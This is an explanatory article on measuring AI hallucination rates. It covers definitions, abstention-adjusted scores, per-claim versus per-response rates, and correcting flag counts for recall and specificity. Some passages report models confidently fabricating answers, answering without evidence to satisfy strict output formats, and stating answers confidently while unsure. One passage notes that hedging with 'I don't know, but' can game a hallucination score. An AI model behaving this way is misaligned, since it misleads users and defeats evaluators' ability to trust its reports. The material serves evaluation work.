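# Measuring AI hallucination rates from a model's own flags, and why models miss their own fabrications

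## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as a flag

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis. Checking thousands of statements by hand to measure how often this happens is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have the model flag the statements it cannot confirm, then count the flags. But flagged statements are not always false, and false statements are not always flagged. How much the two groups overlap depends partly on how we define each.

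A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the pretraining text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels of true or false. Models learn spelling and grammar reliably because these follow regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. If the training text does not contain it, the model can still finish the sentence "She was born on" with a date that has the right form and is almost certainly wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this pressure towards falsehood exists even when the training text contains no errors.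 They also asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know.

### Claims, contradictions and fabrications

Many answers are partly right, so it often makes sense to count claims, the individual checkable statements within an answer, instead of whole answers. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris, founded in 1887." Under their rules, a false detail makes the whole answer a hallucination even if the main point is correct. Someone counting claims would record one true claim, the capital, and one false claim, the founding date.

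Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide factual hallucinations into contradictions and fabrications. A contradiction, such as the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, conflicts with known facts. Their example of a fabrication is an answer claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, when there is no evidence that such an animal ever lived. In the strict sense, a fabrication invents something that does not exist, such as a source, a person or an event. The survey defines it more broadly, as any stated fact that cannot be verified against established knowledge, which includes the tiger but could also include an obscure truth.

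### False, unsettled, unsure

The wider definition combines conditions that are worth separating. A claim is false when it doesn't match the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023", which is false because Jon Fosse won it.

Other claims cannot be confirmed or refuted from any available source. Suppose a model writes that a private citizen was born on 10 September, and no public record gives the date. The claim is either true or false, but nobody working from public records can tell which.

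A model can also make claims it is unsure of. Suppose someone asks a model ten times in what year two countries signed a minor treaty, and five replies give 1847 and five give 1848. One of those years may be right, and a reader could easily check it in a history book. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign of "confabulation", which means answering without enough knowledge to support the answer. For short answers, researchers sometimes call this fabrication as well. "Fabrication" can therefore refer to either missing evidence or a model's uncertainty, and two studies that both report it may have counted different things.

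A model can also be sure of a falsehood, such as a popular misconception that its training text repeats many times, and it can be unsure without showing it in its text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Counting flags misses this unexpressed uncertainty.

### Unverifiable by whom?

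A claim is unverifiable for a given checker when the evidence available to that checker neither confirms nor refutes it, so the same claim can be unverifiable for one checker and not for another. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797". The reference answer doesn't mention 1797, so a checker who has only that answer cannot confirm or refute the addition, though, as they note, it may be accurate. A model without search can rely only on what it learned in training, which may not include the date. A model with search can look for a biography. An Austen scholar would know that she finished an early version, called *First Impressions*, in 1797, and would want to know which manuscript the sentence means.

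Liu, Gangal and colleagues define hallucination relative to a reference, such as a document, a database or the real world. An evaluator must first state the reference, what part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Every claim is then true, false or unknown relative to those choices, and an output counts as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is false if the passage is the reference, but correct if the real world is.

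*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of models that describe pictures, generally counts new factual information as a hallucination if annotators cannot verify it from the image. "This is a beach in Thailand", written about a generic tropical beach, counts even if the photo was taken in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" does not count when the Eiffel Tower is in the background, because annotators can verify the location. The rule is reasonable for testing whether a model says only what the picture supports, but the resulting total can include true statements as well as false ones.

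### How a definition decides a count

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters. They had three small open models answer the same 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Other models then judged the answers against short reference answers, using two definitions of hallucination. The first covers any claim that the reference does not support, while the second covers only claims that conflict with the reference or contain a specific false detail.

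OpenAI's GPT-5.4, acting as judge, marked 297 of 300 answers from Mistral-7B as hallucinations under the first definition and 176 under the second. The human annotator found 153. Much of the excess seems to come from true details missing from the short reference. When the researchers cut the elaborations out of answers, the share of correct answers wrongly marked as hallucinations under the first definition fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The definition's wording had less effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which marked 163 of the same Mistral answers under the first definition and 157 under the second. The paper does not establish why the judges differed.

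*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction between contradiction and fabrication and uses a separate judge prompt for each. The contradiction prompt excludes claims that are merely unsupported, uncertain or difficult to verify. The fabrication prompt covers invented people, studies and quotations, as well as any concrete claim that available reliable sources cannot substantiate. If the judge has no record of a biography, the 1797 manuscript would therefore count as a fabrication but not as a contradiction.

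FAVABench is a collection of 460 passages by ChatGPT and Llama models in which people marked the errors. Of these, 224 contain a contradiction and 198 contain a fabrication, a label that here covers invented, unverifiable and subjective statements; 115 contain both and 153 neither. The share of passages with a hallucination is 49% if only contradictions count and 67% if both types do. The difference comes from 83 passages that have a fabrication label but no contradiction. Because the label doesn't separate invented statements from unverifiable or subjective ones, we can't tell from the totals how many of the 83 contain anything false.

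### The forms a flag can take

A flag is any mark by which a model signals that it cannot vouch for a claim or an answer. Several kinds are in use:

- abstention, where the model declines to answer, with "I don't know" or a code such as "NA"
- a hedge inside the sentence, such as "possibly" or "it might be"
- a tag on one claim, for instance the word "unverified" after a sentence
- a confidence number, such as 70%, that the model reports when asked
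- a verdict that the model gives on its own claims when it rereads the finished answer

Abstention is the easiest flag to count. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received invented microbe names, with explicit permission to answer "NA". Since none of the species existed, any substantive answer was a fabrication. About 66% of the 11,399 replies were abstentions, and 33.6% assigned the imaginary species to a group. The share of fabricated answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models.

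When a question is real, a model that abstains can also withhold a correct answer. Anthropic found that on factual questions, when the models can't look anything up, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

Hedges are harder to classify because the model still makes the claim. Liu, Gangal and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and they consider the second too loose to test unless the model makes it definite, as in "X is 70% likely". If a hallucination must be presented as fact, a clearly hedged false claim is not a hallucination, even though it is false. To measure whether flags land on false claims, an evaluator therefore has to ignore the hedge and judge the underlying claim. Otherwise every hedge on a false claim would remove that claim from the count, and the flags would look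 useless.

A confidence number becomes a flag only when someone picks a threshold, and that threshold can be badly chosen. Liu, Xue and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-6-sol to attach probabilities to its verdicts on text by other authors. It gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of 0.9 or higher, including 69% of its wrong verdicts, so a rule that flagged only verdicts below 0.9 would have missed most of its mistakes. Tags and verdicts from rereading need no threshold, but they depend on the instruction, because marking "unsupported" claims is a different task from marking false ones.

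### Flags against the truth

To compare flags with the truth, a checker sorts every claim by whether the model flagged it and whether it is false. For example, an answer might contain 20 claims, all of which the checker has enough evidence to settle.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Flag recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of false claims that the model flags, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Flag specificity is the share of true claims that it leaves unflagged, 12 of 15, or 80%. Flag precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, 3 of 6, or 50%.

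Of the model's 20 claims, five (25%) were false and six (30%) were flagged. The model flagged three of the false claims and missed two, and its other three flags were on true claims. The similar rates don't show that the model flagged the right claims, because the flag rate would still be 30% if all six flags were on true claims.

The table has no column for unsettled claims, and adding them to the false column changes the results. For example, a second checker with less evidence might be unable to confirm the three true claims that the model flagged, and so label them fabrications. The false column would then hold eight claims, six of them flagged. Recall would rise to 75%, and precision and specificity to 100%, even though the model's answer and flags had not changed. It is safer to report unsettled claims separately.

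Two judges with the same overall score can flag very different shares of responses. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested several judges on 2,675 responses, of which 943 contained something that the supplied source contradicted or did not support. A Perplexity model and gpt-6-sol tied at about 82.7% on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The Perplexity model had a recall of 68.5% and a specificity of 96.8%, while gpt-6-sol had a recall of 94.1% and a specificity of 71.2%. At these rates, the Perplexity model flagged about 26% of the responses and gpt-6-sol about 52%, compared with a true share of 35%.

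Recall, specificity and precision all require a yes-or-no flag. For a graded signal such as a confidence number, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested how well the confidence of five specialised judge models separated their correct verdicts from their errors, and found average AUCs from 0.67 to 0.73.

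## How hallucination rates are calculated when a model may decline to answer

If a model replies "I don't know" when asked for the year of a treaty, nobody can tell whether the year it would have given was right. The reply is neither a hallucination nor a correct answer, so anyone calculating a hallucination rate has to decide how to count it. That decision alone can make the same set of answers look mostly sound or mostly false.

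### One set of answers, three rates

In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, answered 22 correctly and got 26 wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1, answered 24 correctly and got 75 wrong. The hallucination rate depends on what we divide the number of wrong answers by.

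| Wrong answers divided by | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26 / 100 = 26% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| questions the model attempted | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| questions the model did not get right | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

OpenAI calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, including those the model declined to answer. This rate is the right one for predicting how many false answers a model will give to similar questions. A thousand such questions would yield about 260 false answers from gpt-5-thinking-mini and 750 from o4-mini.

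Someone who has been given an answer needs the error rate over attempted questions, and the two models are much closer by this measure. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions and still got most of the rest wrong, so the fact that it often declines to answer is no reason to trust the answers it gives.

Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right shows how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the right one. o4-mini failed to give the right answer 76 times and gave a wrong one in 75 of those cases, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer in only a third of such cases.

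If we treat each abstention as a flag, this rate looks like one minus flag recall. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 of the 78 questions it did not get right, or 67%. But its recall is 67% only if all 52 withheld answers would have been wrong. If 10 of them would have been right, the model flagged 42 of 68 would-be errors, or 62%. We can't tell from the SimpleQA results how many would have been right, because the model never wrote those answers down, and inferring them from the abstentions takes further assumptions.

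### AA-Omniscience and its two scores

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is a harder and more current test. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. For this version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with the 600 it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from the original 6,000-question version.

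Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test. The models have no search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, though it does not state how many points a wrong answer costs, which can itself change how often a model answers. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting scores deal with false answers:

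- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This is the same calculation as in the bottom row of the SimpleQA table, except that the denominator also includes partial answers.

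Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, leads on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Artificial Analysis calculates accuracy over all questions, so the difference between these scores is the share of questions the model got wrong, about 12%. The other 9% are partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is therefore 12 / 21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

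When the model with the most knowledge on this test doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time instead of declining. Taking 57% as the share of all its answers that were false would overstate the number of false answers almost fivefold.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. We can work out roughly what that cost them. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then

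net score = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)]

The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of these is 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. With H at 0.04, their accuracy is at most about 65%. They must have abstained or given a partial answer on roughly a third or more of the questions, and they answered at most 4% wrongly. Someone who cannot check the answers might prefer that to Fable 5.2's 79% right and 12% wrong. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score because missing answers carry no penalty and each correct answer cancels one wrong answer.

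### Why a weak model can have a low rate

LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%. It is a small model, and its name suggests it has about 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models usually know more facts, so a small model near the top of the list needs explaining.

If a small model answers 5 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 87, its hallucination rate is 8 wrong answers out of the 95 questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 8%. But 8 of the 13 answers it gave, or 62%, were false. The same calculation gives about 13% for Fable 5.2. The small model's low hallucination rate comes almost entirely from its 87 abstentions, which increase the denominator without adding to the numerator. Abstaining is better than giving 87 false answers, but it doesn't make the other 13 answers reliable.

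In results that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These figures mean that Haiku got about 22% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. Haiku was far better at declining to answer when it didn't know, but it was no more reliable when it did answer. Leaving aside partial answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

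A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero, though no model abstained from more than 58% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, ahead of one that answered nothing.

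The same issue affects the company's Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that always abstained would score zero on the accuracy component and the maximum on the hallucination component.

The two scores can also change differently from one model to the next. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That works out to wrong answers on about 22.0% of all questions for Fable 5 and 23.8% for Fable 5.1. The net score stayed level because correct and wrong answers increased by about the same amount. The hallucination rate rose by nine points, although wrong answers rose by less than two, because its denominator is only about a third of the questions.

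### Partial answers and hedges

The Fable 5.1 results also show how much the hallucination rate depends on the treatment of partially correct answers. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, which leaves 26.2% that it attempted but did not get fully right. About 23.8% were wrong, so about 2.4% must have been partially correct. The formula includes these in the denominator but not the numerator, which gives the published rate of 72.6%. Counting them as wrong would raise the rate to 80%, and leaving them out altogether would give 78%. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described the rate in this last way, as incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers and abstentions.

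The line between partial and incorrect answers is not very firm. One question in the paper asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partial and "28.0" as incorrect. But the instructions to the grader also include a question about a software version where the reference answer is 1.5.0, and the reply "1.5" is marked incorrect with the explanation that it is correct but incomplete.

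Hedged answers raise a bigger problem, because a grader can treat them as attempts or as abstentions. In another of the paper's examples, the question is who first proposed a well-known thought experiment about fake barns. The model says it doesn't know, but that it "could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The reference answer is Carl Ginet. Under the grader's instructions, this response counts as not attempted because the model said it did not know. The model gets no credit for including the right name, and presumably would have received no penalty if both names had been wrong. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate under this rule by putting "I don't know, but" in front of its guesses.

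That may be acceptable when ranking models, since the reader has at least been warned, but not when testing a model's own flags.

### When every answer is baseless

The test with invented microbe names avoids some of these difficulties, because no substantive answer can be right by luck. The hallucination rate over all questions therefore equals the rate over questions the model did not get right. The rate over attempted questions is always 100%, so it is uninformative.

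Even here, the rate depends on how hedged answers are counted. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, explains that for each of the 200 names, a model could answer "NA" or claim limited, intermediate or extensive knowledge of the species. If only claims of intermediate or extensive knowledge count as hallucinations, the rates range from 0% for the best models to about 65% for the weakest. If "limited" answers also count, as partial hallucinations, the range widens to the 0.5% to 92% mentioned earlier.

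A model's claim to have "limited" knowledge of a species that does not exist could reasonably be counted as a hallucination or not. The claim is false, but "limited" may be the closest thing to a hedge that the answer format offers, and a reader would treat it with more caution than "extensive".

Helmholtz HZI asks models about fake microbe names and gives 3 points for abstaining ("NA"), 2 for claiming "limited" knowledge, 1 for "intermediate" and 0 for "extensive", then averages the points over the names. This average can hide large differences between models. A model that always answers "limited" scores 2.0, and so does one that abstains on two thirds of the names and claims extensive knowledge of the rest. The second model is much more dangerous to rely on, because a third of its replies are confident inventions. A model that always answered "NA" would score a perfect 3, whether or not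 it knew anything about real microbes.

OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-5.2 by removing the charts from a set of questions about them, so that any answer was baseless. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking still answered in 88.8% of cases when the prompt set a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer", and in 54% when the format was looser. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, answered in about 34% of cases with either format. OpenAI explains that the newer model prioritized following the format over abstaining. An instruction to output only an integer leaves no permitted way to say that the chart is missing, so a rate measured with such prompts partly reflects how strictly the model follows instructions.

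### Rates per claim and per response

The rates described so far are based on a single grade for each reply. For longer replies, an evaluator can count either the false claims or the replies that contain at least one. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check replies to prompts typical of ChatGPT use, and reported both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of replies with at least one major factual error.

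Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports hallucinations in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The rate fell by 47% per claim and 34% per response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, rates per claim are far lower because most responses contain many claims. OpenAI also cautions that the models it used to find the errors may make errors themselves.

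The simplest way to connect the two rates is to assume that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim in a response makes another neither more nor less likely. If each claim has a probability p of being false, it has a probability 1 − p of being true. All n claims in a response are then true with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the response contains at least one false claim is

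1 − (1 − p)^n

If the error rate per claim, p, is 0.8%, a response with 10 claims has about an 8% chance of containing at least one error. The chance is 21% for 30 claims and 55% for 100. A model can therefore have a very low error rate per claim and still make an error in most of its long reports.

Real errors need not be independent. Suppose a model writes 100 responses of 10 claims each, and 30 of the 1,000 claims are false, a rate of 3% per claim. If the errors were independent, about 26 responses would contain at least one. If the model never made more than one error per response, 30 would. But if it fabricated every claim in three responses and got everything else right, only those three would contain errors.

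A rate per response well below the formula's prediction suggests that the false claims are clustered in fewer responses. Clustering doesn't show that one error led to another, because a model that does well on most topics and badly on a few obscure ones would produce clustered errors even if the errors within each topic were independent. Differences in response length also push the rate below what the formula predicts from the average length, because several false claims can occur in the same long response. A rate above the prediction would suggest that errors are spread more evenly than chance would produce.

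An earlier OpenAI chart for GPT-5 includes the number of correct claims per response, so we can compare the formula with real results. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5% of the total, so there are about 7.5 claims per response. The table uses the same method for the other models.

| Model | Share of claims that are false | Total claims per response | Predicted share of responses with any error | Reported share with a major error |
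|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The reported shares are between about a sixth and a third of the predicted ones. The rate per claim includes any factual error, while the rate per response includes only major ones, so this gap does not necessarily mean that errors cluster heavily. For gpt-5-thinking, 100 responses would contain about 750 claims, of which 34 would be false. If all 34 were in the 4.8 responses with a major error, about seven of the seven or eight claims in each of those responses would be false, which seems unlikely. It is more plausible that many of the 34 were minor errors in responses that OpenAI did not count.

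GPT-5.2's rates of 0.8% and 5.8% are consistent with responses of seven or eight claims in which errors are independent and all major. They are equally consistent with longer responses in which errors cluster or are often minor. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would need to define error the same way for both rates and know how many claims each response contained.

The per-claim and per-response rates can move in opposite directions. In the earlier chart, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In the figures Aigazine gives from the GPT-5.2 card, the same model has rates of 1.1% and 7.3%. Someone comparing the two documents would find that the model had become much more accurate per claim but less accurate per response. OpenAI notes in that card that its comparison values come from the latest versions of its models, and the prompts,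 the grader or the access to web search may also have changed.

How hallucination is defined can matter more than whether it is counted per claim or per answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports both rates for systems that retrieve legal texts before answering, including on questions written by experts. GPT-4 often had slightly lower overall rates than GPT-5 on both measures, but GPT-5 had the lower rates when only claims that contradict the evidence counted. The rates per answer were often among the highest for questions built on a false assumption, which many of the systems accepted. The best reply to such a question is to correct the assumption, and evaluators who sort replies only into right, wrong and abstained have to decide where that correction belongs.

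## From a count of flags to an estimate of the true rate

An evaluator who knows a model's flag recall and specificity can turn its flag rate into an estimate of its hallucination rate.

### What a flag rate is made of

Let π stand for the share of a model's claims that are false, and f for the share that it flags. Flags on false claims make up recall × π of all claims. The remaining claims, 1 − π, are true, and the model flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding these together gives

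f = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Suppose two models each make 1,000 claims.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims (π) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| False claims flagged (recall) | 100 (50%) | 90 (90%) |
| True claims flagged | 40 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| All flags (f) | 140 (14%) | 180 (18%) |

Model B makes half as many false claims as model A but flags more claims. Anyone who read the flag rate as a hallucination rate would prefer model A, even though it leaves 100 false claims unflagged and model B leaves only 10.

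Half of model B's flags are on true claims, even though its specificity is 90%, because it makes nine true claims for every false one. The share of mistaken flags grows as errors become rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for fabricated citations, estimates that when 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of the best tools' flags are correct. If such a tool caught 80% of the fabrications, it would flag 10% of all references, five times the share that are actually fabricated.

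Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model labels a daily sample of content. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of its detections are false. Missed violations can at worst reduce a small count to zero, but false alarms can multiply it, so Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

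### Solving for the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate in terms of the flag rate:

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The estimated true rate for model A is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%. For model B it is 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Its denominator is Youden's index, J, which is 1 when the flags are perfect and 0 when the model flags true and false claims at the same rate.

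Sometimes the correction hardly changes the result. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. On 200 skills with known answers, the classifier had a recall of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, so the corrected rate is 26.5%. Misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, but only because the true rate was close to 25%, the rate at which this classifier's errors cancel exactly. If 2% of skills were vulnerable, the same classifier would flag 7.3% of them.

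The correction can also be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model searched 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable and found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After human reviewers examined its classifications, a simulation based on their findings lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

### When flags barely track the truth

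Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. Model B has a J of 0.80, so an error of one percentage point in its flag rate moves the estimate by 1.25 points. The effect is much larger for a model with a recall of 20% and a specificity of 90%, which has a J of 0.10. If 20% of that model's claims are false, it flags 12% of its claims. A flag rate of 13% would give an estimate of 30%, and a flag rate of 11% would give 10%. With 1,000 claims, chance alone often moves the flag rate by a percentage point.

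Errors in specificity similarly distort the estimate. If the evaluator believed this model's specificity was 92%, the estimate would be 33%. At 88%, the estimate would be zero. If the model's actual recall were 10% instead of 20%, J would be zero. The model would then flag 10% of its claims whatever share of them was false, and no formula could recover the true rate from the count.

The estimate turns negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4's specificity was 96.8%, which is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. This is sensible, but a zero obtained this way means only that false alarms could account for all the detections.

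A flag rate near zero is also uninformative when recall is low. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automatic pass-or-fail check that the company ran on its conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check's recall on defects like these is therefore probably below 13%. When f is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whenever recall and specificity add up to more than 1, so it cannot reveal any of the 23 defects.

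Zhang and colleagues also estimate the true defect rate behind a reported rate of 10%, given a recall of about 20%. The estimate ranges from 29% to 56%, depending on specificity. They treat this as a rough illustration because they did not measure specificity, and because their recall is a share of recurring problems while the defect rate is a share of conversations.

Recall was low because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded each conversation, and in a larger set of 220 it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but these notes could not affect the check. A count of flags can therefore be close to zero even when a model has identified many of the problems, if the system gives it no way to flag them.

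### Borrowed recall and specificity

Each model needs its own measurements of recall and specificity, even though these require claims whose truth someone has established. If we apply model B's recall and specificity to model A's flags, the estimate for model A is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%. Model A's true rate is 20%, twice model B's 10%, but this estimate makes it look like half of model B's. Applying model A's figures to model B gives 29% instead of 10%.

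Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. In the terms used here, with enough data the estimate is off by

[π × (actual recall − assumed recall) + (1 − π) × (assumed specificity − actual specificity)] / assumed J

For model A with model B's figures, the error is [0.2 × (0.50 − 0.90) + 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.95)] / 0.80, or −15 points. Collecting more flags does not reduce this error, because it comes from the assumed values, not chance.

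Even a single judge's recall can vary greatly with the material. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Longer records may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who applied the short-record figures to an agent that works in many steps would greatly overestimate the judges' recall.

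Comparing models is especially risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge and the same error rates assumed for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimator put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. But the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval of −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

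Prompt wording may also shift error rates. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and had an automatic scorer mark the answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 in 38) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 in 21) under another. These counts are small, and a statistical test could not rule out that all six prompts had the same underlying rate. The reference labels also came from another language model, not from people.

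Crayton then tried to correct the comparison between two of the prompts, using recall and specificity measured on 48 answers per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Measuring recall and specificity separately for each prompt avoids the bias of using shared values, but leaves fewer labels for each measurement.

### Checking a random sample

Checking a sample of the model's claims against outside evidence is more dependable. The sample has to include both flagged and unflagged claims, chosen at random within each group.

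Take model A again, with 140 flagged claims and 860 unflagged ones. An evaluator checks 70 of the flagged claims and finds that 50 are false, then checks 172 of the unflagged claims and finds that 20 are false. Each group counts in proportion to its share of all claims:

0.14 × 50/70 + 0.86 × 20/172 = 0.10 + 0.10 = 20%

The evaluator can also measure the quality of the flags from the sample, without assuming any numbers or borrowing them from another model. Flag precision is 50/70, or 71%. False claims make up 20% of all claims and flagged false claims make up 10%, so recall is 50%. Among the unflagged claims, which a reader would be most inclined to trust, 20/172, or 11.6%, are false.

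The evaluator checked half of the flagged claims but only a fifth of the unflagged ones, so each false claim in the flagged sample counts as two and each one in the unflagged sample counts as five. This gives an estimated total of 50 × 2 + 20 × 5 = 200 false claims. Without these weights, the estimated hallucination rate would be 29% (70 of the 242 checked claims were false) and the estimated recall would be 71% (the model flagged 50 of those 70). Both figures are too high because the evaluator checked a larger share of the flagged claims.

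An audit that deliberately picks difficult cases, without recording the chance of picking each one, can show how a scorer fails but cannot correct this distortion. Crayton reports two audits of the same scorer, one concentrated on hard cases and one balanced across models and prompts. For a neutral prompt that asked the models to reconsider their answers, the scorer's precision was 67% in the first audit and 96% in the second.

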